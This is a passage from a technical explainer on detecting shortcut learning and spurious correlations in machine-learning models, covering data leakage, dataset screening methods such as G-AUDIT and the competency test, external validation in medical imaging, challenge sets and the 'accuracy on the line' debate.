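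A common form of leakage puts closely related examples in both the training and test sets. Suppose each patient has three chest X-rays and a developer randomly assigns 80% of the images to training. For each test image, there is about a 96% chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) that at least one of the patient's other two images is in the training set. The model may then recognise the patient's anatomy instead of the disease. If the developer splits by patient, so that all of a patient's images go into the same set, recognising patients can't raise test accuracy.

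The three problems therefore produce different patterns:

| | Training set | Random split | Split by patient, same hospitals | Data in which the cue no longer matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Leakage through shared patients | High | High | Low | Low |
| Shortcut based on a hospital's mark | High | High | High | Low |

A model can both rely on a shortcut and overfit. A large network that uses a shortcut and memorises the exceptions could score 100% in training and 95% on a random split, which looks like mild overfitting. Errors concentrated among examples where the cue and the label disagree indicate a shortcut.

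Leakage can also come from the input, in which case splitting by patient doesn't help. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that used ink marks as a shortcut. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the input contained their judgment. To find such leaks, a developer has to ask when and why each piece of information entered the record, and whether it will exist before the model makes its prediction.

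### What a random split is good for

A random split is an easy way to find overfitting and to reject models that haven't learned the task even on familiar data. It can also be the right final test when the model will be used on data from the same distribution. For example, an archive may label a random sample of its documents, train a model on part of the sample, and use the model to label the rest of the archive. The held-out part gives a fair estimate of the model's average accuracy on the remaining documents even if the model uses a shortcut, though the model can still do badly on a minority of them.

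The held-out score also provides a baseline for other tests. A model that scores 60% on shifted data has dropped 35 points if it scored 95% on the held-out split, but only 2 points if it scored 62%. A large drop suggests that the model relies on a shortcut, although the shifted examples may also be harder for other reasons.

A developer can treat models with similar held-out scores as tied and use a shifted test to choose between them. If the developer had treated models within two points of the best as tied, B would have remained a candidate. B would then have beaten A by 34.5 points on a test in which the cue matched the label half the time.

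## Screening the dataset for suspect attributes

To test a model on data where a cue no longer matches the label, a developer needs to know which cue the model might use. Before training, the developer can screen the dataset for suspect attributes, which are those that predict the label and that a model could read from the input. Statistical analysis can identify these attributes, but deciding which are spurious requires knowledge of the task.

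### Which attributes count as spurious

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it isn't causal, for example because a third factor produces both variables. Machine learning researchers rarely use the word this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 gave a lack of causation as the reason. More common reasons were that the correlation does not generalise to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), causes harm (80) or is not one a person would use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

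The causal definition is a poor guide to what a model should ignore. Bell and Wang point out that tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the relation is stable, so a model could predict tidal range from moonlight reasonably well.

Context can be legitimate evidence in the same way. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that understanding language depends on context, because speakers leave most of what they mean unsaid. Someone who reads that a woman received a gift will assume she was happy, although some gifts disappoint. Removing every such correlation from the training data would also remove this common-sense knowledge.

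But defaults can change. Another of their examples is the question "Who is president of the United States?" In 2022, the sensible answer was Joe Biden. A model that learned this answer without the date would have been wrong three years later.

An attribute can be unsuitable for a model to use even if its correlation with the label is stable. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so a mention of such a group helps predict whether a post is abusive. But a moderation model that relies on this correlation will penalise innocent posts containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian", for a reason the people who wrote them would not accept.

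We can therefore treat an attribute as legitimate evidence if its relation to the label will hold wherever people use the model, and if those people would accept it as a reason for the answer. If either condition fails, the attribute is spurious. Grass might be acceptable evidence for a camera that only films one pasture, but not for an app that identifies animals in photographs from anywhere.

To apply the criterion, a developer has to state who will use the model and where. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely do this, even though no correlation would hold under every possible change in the data.

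In text, one can often judge whether a word is a suspect attribute by imagining a replacement. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses the sentence "the pizza was amazing", from a collection of reviews where both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is also more fragile, since it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism.

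Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label from features that affect it but don't determine it alone. They consider the second type more common in language tasks. Negation is one example. Adding "not" to a sentence can turn agreement into contradiction, so a model should take the word into account, but answering "contradiction" whenever it appears is a shortcut.

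### G-AUDIT: utility and detectability

Medical datasets often record how, when and where each example was collected, so developers have many attributes to check. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin images from two clinics, one of which mainly treated patients at high risk of cancer. The clinics used different cameras, and one clinic regularly placed rulers in its photographs to track lesion growth. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer, and then fail on smartphone photographs.

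G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, ranks attributes by the risk that a model will use them as shortcuts. It gives each attribute two scores (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, 2025). Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a model can infer the attribute from the input. A shortcut needs both. Detectability matters because a model usually receives only the image or text, not the accompanying records.

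Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the label, or its uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. Suppose two clinics supply equal numbers of images, and 60% of the lesions are malignant at one and 20% at the other. Overall, 40% are malignant, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. The entropies within the clinics are 0.97 and 0.72 bits, or 0.85 on average. Knowing the clinic therefore removes 0.12 bits, about 13% of the uncertainty. G-AUDIT also adjusts the score for chance and for the number of categories.

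The researchers measure detectability by training a separate network to predict the attribute from the input. They divide the dataset into several parts, train on all but one, predict the attribute in the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction. Detectability is the mutual information between these predictions and the attribute's true values.

When an attribute correlates with the label, a network can predict the attribute without detecting it in the image. In an earlier version of the method, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, invented an "artifact". They left the images unchanged and gave each one a random tag, which they made more common among malignant lesions. Networks predicted the tag well above chance, because they could recognise malignancy and guess the tag from that. If 90% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones had the tag, a perfect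 cancer detector would predict it with 90% accuracy.

Measuring detectability among examples with the same label solves this, because a predictor can no longer infer the tag from malignancy. When Pavlak and colleagues measured it this way, the apparent detectability disappeared. G-AUDIT trains a separate predictor for each label value when the label affects the input, as a disease affects an image.

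Separating the data by label can create a false correlation when the input determines the label, rather than the reverse. Suppose injuries and a disease are unrelated in the whole population, but both can kill. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had the disease. In such cases, Drenkow and colleagues measure detectability without separating the data by label.

### What G-AUDIT flagged

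The researchers plot each attribute as a point, with utility on one axis and detectability on the other. The attributes that score high on both are the main suspects. They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, with the task of telling malignant from benign lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
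| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's height, width and year have nothing to do with cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic it came from. The researchers resized every image to the same dimensions before training the predictors, so the networks must have predicted the original size from other traces in the images.

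Skin colour was fairly detectable but had no utility, which means a model would gain nothing by using it to predict malignancy in this dataset. The model could still be less accurate for some skin colours than for others. Age had some utility, but Pavlak and colleagues left it off their list of concerns because it is also a medically relevant risk factor. Neither score can be used to tell such a risk factor from a spurious attribute.

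To find out how much harm an attribute with a utility as low as 0.05 could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, easily visible mark to the images and varied how closely it followed the label. They then tested the trained models on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. When the mark's utility was similar to that of the three main suspects, AUROC was about 0.2 lower on these images than on images where the mark followed the label as it had in training. This drop is an approximate upper limit, because a real attribute may be harder to detect and its relation to the label may not reverse completely.

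Another task was to judge whether a doctor's wording stigmatised the patient, using 5,201 annotated passages from medical records. The most suspect attribute was the clinical specialty, which again reflects how the data arose. It had more utility than the patient's race or sex for passages about compliance with treatment and about appearance or demeanour.

A model that relies on medical specialty can still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in the records were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

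Missing values can also be suspect attributes. When Drenkow and colleagues screened intensive care records used to predict patient deaths, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. Hospitals differ in which tests they order, so a missing result can reveal where a patient was treated. A developer who discards incomplete records before screening would miss this cue.

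Experiments with planted cues support using both scores. Pavlak and colleagues altered skin images in 36 ways, varying the type of alteration and how strongly it correlated with malignancy. Their method detected 32 of these and missed four, all of which used light image compression that had almost no effect on the models trained to find cancer. Among alterations with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage. The method also detected noise too faint for people to see.

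### The competency test for single words

For text, a developer can treat every word as an attribute and check whether it occurs too often with one label. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) built a statistical test for this on the strong assumption that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. "Amazing" can appear in a negative review, for instance after "not" or as sarcasm, so a competent reader wouldn't decide from that word alone. With three equally common labels, each should apply to a third of the examples that contain any given word.

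They model departures from this ideal by assuming that the collector discards some examples. Suppose positive and negative reviews containing "amazing" are equally common, but the collector rejects a fraction r of the negative ones and draws again. For every positive review kept, the collector keeps 1 − r negative ones, so the positive share becomes 1/(2 − r). Rejecting one in five negative reviews raises that share from 50% to 56%, and collecting more reviews in the same way won't lower it.

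The test compares the observed share p̂ with the expected share p₀, given n occurrences of the word:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. Suppose a word appears in 900 examples of a balanced three-class dataset and 45% of them belong to one class. The expected share is 1/3, so the denominator is √((1/3 × 2/3)/900) = 0.0157, and z = (0.45 − 0.333)/0.0157 ≈ 7.4. The class has 405 examples with the word, which is 105 more than the expected 300, while a typical chance difference is about 14.

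### Multiple testing and dataset size

A dataset contains so many words that some will look suspicious by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MultiNLI. At a significance level of 0.01, they could expect about 280 false alarms per class even if no word were related to the label.

They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.01/28,000, or about 0.00000036. A word then needs a z of about 5 to be flagged, and the word in the example easily exceeds this threshold. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm across the 28,000 tests at or below 1%.

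A flag still says little about how strong the correlation is, because z grows with the square root of n:

| Occurrences of the word | Share in one class | z | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45% | 2.3 | No |
| 900 | 40% | 4.2 | No |
| 900 | 45% | 7.4 | Yes |
| 90,000 | 34.3% | 6.2 | Yes |

The share for the word in the last row is only one percentage point above the expected share. In a large enough dataset, the test will flag any word whose true share differs from a third, and hardly any word's share is exactly a third. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer flagged words when they used only 24% of SNLI. With a stricter correction for multiple testing, it would take a larger dataset to flag these words, but they would still be flagged because the correlations are real.

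Ranking words by the strength of the correlation alone favors rare words, because a word that occurs once always has 100% of its occurrences in one class. A developer needs to consider the strength of the correlation, the number of occurrences and the meaning of the word together.

Weak correlations may still be harmful. Among the words with the highest z in SNLI were "for" and "to", which are common and only slightly more frequent in one class. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it one-word inputs. The model gave each class a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that class than for the 50 with the lowest. But one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the experiment may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

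Eisenstein accepts the test as a way to find candidates but disagrees that every flagged word is spurious. Both "pizza" and "amazing" would be flagged, although only "pizza" is irrelevant to the sentiment. Gardner and colleagues agree that "amazing" is useful for sorting real reviews, but they object to it when the goal is to measure whether a machine understands language. Whether a correlation is a problem therefore depends on the intended use.

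### Traces of the camera

Someone who knows the task can judge a list of attributes but may not think of every attribute that belongs on it. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. They found that these numbers depend on how a picture was taken and processed as well as on what it shows. An encoder can produce more similar numbers for two pictures because they share a camera model or compression setting.

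In 2026, Stojnić and colleagues measured how much of this information a simple classifier could recover from an encoder's output. When the encoder was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the classifier picked the correct camera manufacturer from nine options 23.8% of the time, compared with 11% for uniform guessing. It picked the correct amount of resizing from three options 63.4% of the time. The encoder's output therefore contains some information about the camera, but far too little to identify it reliably.

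This information also affected which images the encoder represented as similar. The researchers classified each test image by finding the stored images most similar to it. In one condition, the stored images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and in the other, the stored images of the wrong classes did. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the conditions, and by 4.2 points in the same comparison with resizing.

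Another experiment suggests that a developer who checks only for known attributes will miss others to which the model has become sensitive. Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet so that each class tended to have its own compression setting, then trained networks on it. As they strengthened this link, the networks encoded more information about compression, but also about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture. The networks seem to have learned to use faint pixel traces in general.

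Replacing photographs with generated images may not help. Networks trained on images from Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression settings, still encoded about as much of this information as networks trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the image generator reproduced traces from its own training data.

### What screening misses

A developer can calculate an attribute's utility only if someone has recorded it. Most images in the web collection studied by Stojnić and colleagues lacked camera data. Pavlak and colleagues needed extra labels published by other researchers to screen skin images for rulers and ink marks. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK can propose cues in text automatically. A classifier given only part of the input can show that some cue exists but can't identify it.

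Screening attributes one at a time also misses combinations. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a training set of four short reviews:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Every word appears once with each label, so the competency test would flag none of them, even in a thousand copies of this set. But each pair of words determines the label, so a model could memorise "very good" as positive and then misclassify "not very good".

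The same can happen with medical records. Suppose one clinic uses a flash for malignant lesions and no flash for benign ones, and a second clinic does the reverse. If both see the same proportion of cancers and use the flash equally often, neither the clinic nor the flash has any utility alone, but together they predict every diagnosis.

Testing all combinations quickly becomes impractical. A vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million pairs, and most of the pairs that occur are rare. After a Bonferroni correction for that many tests, the screen would not flag even a pair that appeared ten times, always with the same label. A developer can still test a few combinations chosen from knowledge of how the data were collected, such as clinic with camera or annotator with wording.

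## Building test sets in which the shortcut stops working

After screening a dataset for suspect attributes, a developer can check whether a model relies on one of them by testing the model on examples where that attribute no longer predicts the right answer. The easiest way to get such examples is to pick them out of the existing test data and score them separately. With more effort, a developer can keep a whole source, such as a hospital, out of the training data, select test examples so that the attribute and the label are unrelated, or pay people to write new examples.

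### Scores by group

If the records include the suspected cue, the developer can split the test set into groups and report accuracy in each. A model that does much worse where the cue conflicts with the label probably relies on the cue, or on something that accompanies it. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), a study of small transformers (the type of network used in language models), uses a simple version of this design. It has two test sets of 2,048 examples each, one containing only cases where the cue fits the label and the other only cases where it doesn't.

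Both scores matter because, when there are two labels, a model that always answers the opposite of what the cue suggests gets 0% on the first set, where the cue points to the right label, and 100% on the second, where it points to the wrong one.

The main difficulty is that minority groups are small. For a group of n independent examples and a measured accuracy p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

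1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, this gives:

| Examples in the group | Margin either way, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 11 | 23.6 |
| 20 | 17.5 |
| 133 | 6.8 |
| 500 | 3.5 |
| 642 | 3.1 |

The first row roughly matches what a developer would get by setting aside a random fifth of the Waterbirds training set, which has only 56 waterbirds on land. The official validation set has 133 and the test set has 642. With 20 examples, a score of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 60% to over 90%, which is too wide a range to be much use.

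Collecting more data at random is an inefficient way to enlarge a minority group. Getting 500 examples requires a random sample of 10,000 if the group makes up 5% of the data, and 100,000 if it makes up 0.5%. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) used Waterbirds, which has a 5% minority share, and BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which age correlates with gender, which has a 0.5% share. BFFHQ had so few minority examples that the researchers combined several versions of it. Searching directly for the rare combination, such as photographs of gulls in forests, usually takes less work.

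Small groups also bias the worst-group score downwards. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups, with 20 test examples per group. The lowest of the four measured scores will average about 71%, because taking the minimum selects a group that scored low by chance. With 500 examples per group, it will average about 78%. A developer who compares models by worst-group accuracy should therefore test them all on the same examples.

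The formula also assumes independent examples. Three X-rays of one patient carry less information than one X-ray from each of three patients, so the margin should reflect the number of patients.

### Holding out a hospital

Group scores require the developer to know the attribute and have a record of it, but holding out a whole site requires neither. The developer trains on data from some hospitals and tests on data from another, which changes the scanners, the marks on the images and the patients at once. Medical researchers call this external validation. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that researchers often test chest X-ray models only on images from the same population sample as the training data.

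In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. Images labeled as pneumonia made up 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. A network trained on data from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sites, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

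The pooled AUROC of 0.931 also overstated how well the network performed within each of the first two sites. The network's AUROC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Pooling the images raised the score because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no information except the site, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

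We can check this figure because the AUROC of a rule with only two possible scores is the average of the share of positive examples that get the higher score and the share of negative examples that get the lower one. Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set, and the NIH supplied about 80% of the images without pneumonia, so the average is 0.86. A network could easily use this rule, since another network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites.

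To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the problem, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients. Each had 10,000 patients from each site and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, but they divided the cases differently between the sites:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC on the same two sites | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
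| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did better on the familiar sites when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis. With equal prevalence, it did about as well in Indiana as on the familiar sites. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because only the relation between hospital and disease changed. However, the Indiana scores are imprecise because that test set had only 39 pneumonia cases. Their margins are about 0.09 either way, so the differences within the last column could be due to chance.

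A site can be a single department within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). A network identified the department correctly in all 6,254 test images. Even a model meant for one hospital may therefore need a test that holds out a department or a scanner.

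### COVID-19 detectors

During the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their second used two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, a positive one with 1,596 images and a negative one with 96,270.

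DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the training dataset. On the other dataset, it fell to 0.70 in one direction and 0.76 in the other. Chance is 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over it. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be less prone to shortcuts because its two collections came from one region, but the collections covered different hospitals and periods.

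Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones. As a remedy, DeGrave and Janizek propose that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

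### Shortcuts that work at the new site too

A good external score doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the new site may share it. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in images from new hospitals, so sex would help on an external test too if infection rates differed between men and women everywhere. Shortcuts may therefore account for some of the remaining score of 0.70 or 0.76.

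Treatment can create a shortcut that works at almost every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. As Zech and colleagues point out, a model that relies on the tube could miss patients in an emergency department who have not had one inserted yet. Scoring the model separately on patients with and without tubes would reveal this problem, which a test at a second hospital would not detect if the patients there had already been treated.

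The choice of held-out site therefore matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses three versions of Colored MNIST. Colour predicts the label in the same direction in two versions, and in the opposite direction in the third. Several training methods did well on the first two and poorly on the third. A developer who held out only one of the first two would have seen no problem.

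### Matched test sets

In a matched test set, examples are selected so that the suspect attributes are unrelated to the label. With one attribute, the developer can take equal numbers of examples with and without it for each label, as Sagawa and colleagues did with the backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set. Weighting the two groups within each label equally when averaging their accuracies has the same effect without discarding any examples. Balancing becomes impractical with many attributes, since ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations for each label, so developers usually pair each positive example with the most similar negative one.

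Researchers at Mount Sinai did this for hip fractures. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a model on 17,587 X-rays, of which 572 showed a fracture. The test data had 207 fractures among 5,970 images. For each fracture, they selected the non-fracture image whose recorded attributes were most similar, using each image only once. They tested the same model on increasingly strict matches:

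| Test set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All test images | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers with and without fracture, chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched for body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched for hospital variables, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than guessing. It had apparently predicted fractures from who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them. Matching only for age and sex, as some medical studies do, would not have revealed this.

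The individual steps are harder to interpret. Matching for pain and falls also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two most common scanners, so some of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may be due to the scanners. The fully matched set had 411 images from only 186 patients.

The result applies to this model, not to fracture detection in general. Badgeley and colleagues had shrunk the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised each one in ten numbers, which may have removed the signs of a fracture. They ran the same kind of test on an earlier model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. That model used higher-resolution images zoomed in on the hip joint and was trained on more fractures. But its test was also easier, because fewer recorded variables were available to match on.

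### Other reasons for a lower score

A shifted test set may contain harder cases. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scored each image by how confusing it was for a model. Shifted test sets had more images with high scores, and this was a major source of the drop in accuracy. Difficulty and shortcuts overlap as explanations here, because the paper attributes some of the confusion to spurious correlations, such as a sea background that makes a model answer "ship".

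A more direct check is to train a second model on data from the new site and test both models on the same images. The pneumonia study allows this comparison:

| Trained at | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC at the NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 |

The Mount Sinai model's score fell by 0.085 when it was tested on NIH images. But the NIH's own model reached only 0.750 on those images, so they were harder to classify, and only 0.033 of the drop is specific to the outside model. The NIH model's score fell by just 0.055 at Mount Sinai, yet it was 0.107 below the local model's. The drop in score therefore overstated the problem for the Mount Sinai model and understated it for the NIH model.

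Even this comparison doesn't separate shortcuts from differences in labeling, because the local model learns the local labels. Mount Sinai used a looser standard than the other sites, counting an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. DeGrave and colleagues faced a similar problem, since a patient can test positive for COVID-19 and have a normal X-ray. They relabeled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, and the gap remained.

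Changed prevalence is easier to deal with. If a model detects 90% of sick patients and clears 70% of healthy ones, its accuracy is 72% when a tenth of patients are sick and 80% when half are. AUROC does not change with prevalence as long as the sick and healthy patients are otherwise the same. When Badgeley and colleagues discarded non-fracture images at random, the share of fractures rose from 3% to 50%, but AUROC barely changed. Pooling sites with different prevalence can change AUROC, as the pneumonia study showed.

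Matching can also make a test harder. Patients without a fracture who resemble fracture patients in every recorded way may have other bone problems that look like a fracture. A developer can check for this by asking radiologists to read both the matched and random test sets.

### Challenge sets

When existing data contain too few cases that break the shortcut, people can write them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this for language inference in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, which introduced HANS. The task is to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. HANS targets three shortcuts, which answer "follows" if the second sentence:

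- uses only words from the first. "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer".
- is an unbroken sequence of words from the first. "The nurse beside the pilot sneezed" does not imply "The pilot sneezed".
- is a complete grammatical unit of the first. "If the baker left, the shop closed" does not imply "The baker left".

The researchers generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. In half of them the second sentence follows from the first, so a model that uses these shortcuts scores 50%. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All did very well when the second sentence followed. When it didn't, BERT was right less than a fifth of the time for each shortcut, although it scored 84% on the ordinary test. Training on MultiNLI favored the word-overlap shortcut. Among training pairs in which the second sentence used only words from the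 first, 2,158 supported the shortcut and 261 contradicted it.

Those scores are now out of date, but the design is still useful, though it doesn't rule out another explanation. A model might answer "follows" whenever it meets the odd, repetitive sentences that templates produce, and would then show the same pattern without relying on word overlap. To rule this out, researchers could add template sentences with little overlap and check that the model can still answer "does not follow".

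A larger limitation is that HANS tests for only the shortcuts its makers thought of. Contrast sets partly avoid this. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to existing test examples, usually changing the correct answer. An editor might turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one by changing a few phrases. If a model relies on something the edit left alone, such as the film's genre, it gives the same answer both times and gets one wrong, even if the editor didn't know about that shortcut.

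The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions. On a task of judging statements about pairs of photographs, another model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%. They also measured consistency, the share of cases in which a model labelled the original and all its edits correctly, which was only 30.1% on the photograph task. Unlike HANS, a contrast set does not identify the cue behind a failure, and the model may instead have processed the edited phrase incorrectly.

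*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduced a more recent challenge set for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mixtures of challenge cases and ordinary questions. They put each type of spurious correlation in either the training set or the test set, never both, so the models could not learn the test cues during training. As the share of challenge cases in training rose, both models got better at unseen challenge cases and worse at ordinary questions.

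The paper suggests that some of the models' accuracy on ordinary questions may have come from shortcuts. That accuracy may also have dropped because each added challenge case replaced an ordinary question, so the models had fewer of those to train on. In either case, a developer who looked only at the challenge score would miss the drop.

### Accuracy on the line

For many datasets, ordinary accuracy already predicts the results of these tests, which makes the tests less useful for choosing between models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested large numbers of models on both ordinary and shifted data, and found that models with higher ordinary accuracy usually had higher shifted accuracy too. On a suitably scaled plot, the models fall close to a rising line, a pattern the researchers called "accuracy on the line".

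*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared training methods on seven datasets, each with data from several sources. Carefully tuned standard training did as well as methods designed to cope with new sources. Some researchers concluded from such results that shortcuts that help on ordinary data but hurt on shifted data are rare in practice.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of the benchmarks they audited are flawed because the shift from training to test data does not change the spurious correlation in a way that harms a model relying on it. Such a benchmark can't show whether a model uses the shortcut.

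The earlier example of models A and B shows how this happens. B ignores the cue and has 94% accuracy, while A scores 99% where the cue matches the label and 20% where it doesn't. Imagine a series of models between them, with reliance s running from 0 for B to 1 for A. If the cue matches the label in a fraction q of the test examples, a model's accuracy in percent is

q(94 + 5s) + (1 − q)(94 − 74s) = 94 + s(79q − 74)

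Relying more on the cue raises accuracy whenever q is above 74/79, or about 93.7%, where A and B tie. The models that rely most on the cue therefore score highest on both the ordinary test, where q = 95%, and a shifted test with q = 94%, and the points form a rising line. At q = 50%, the order reverses. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition for a reliable benchmark: the shift must reverse the spurious correlation or weaken it enough.

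The choice of models also affects whether a line appears. Three models that ignore the cue and have 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy will form a rising line at any value of q. A line can therefore appear because the models differ mostly in skill, even if the test would expose a shortcut. A small or noisy test set can also fail to show a line even if the shortcut still works on it. Whether a line appears is a useful warning, but the developer still has to check whether the cue predicts the label in the test set.

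Averaging over a whole test set can also hide the effect. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for subsets in which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test examples. A search like this will find some subsets by chance, but the examples in these subsets also shared recognisable content, which chance alone would not explain.

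Similar doubts apply to text. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that out-of-distribution question-answering datasets reflect the failures that matter in use. They compare results on these datasets with shortcuts already documented in question-answering models.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) passes on advice that developers choose benchmarks without "accuracy on the line", a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and avoid averaging results across datasets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also recommend looking for events, such as a pandemic, that changed a correlation naturally.

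If the cue is known, a developer can check a shifted test set before using it by scoring a rule that predicts from that cue alone. On the balanced Waterbirds test set, a rule that predicts the type of bird from the background is 50% accurate. If it were 90% accurate, a model could do well on the test while ignoring the birds.

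## Removing parts of the input

A shifted test set needs examples in which the cue and the label disagree, and these can be hard to find. An input ablation uses examples the developer already has. The developer removes the part of the input that should determine the answer, such as the bird in a photograph, and measures accuracy on what is left. If accuracy stays well above chance, the remaining input contains a cue. The developer needs to know which part of the input should matter, but doesn't have to suspect a particular cue in advance.

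### Masking at test time or before training

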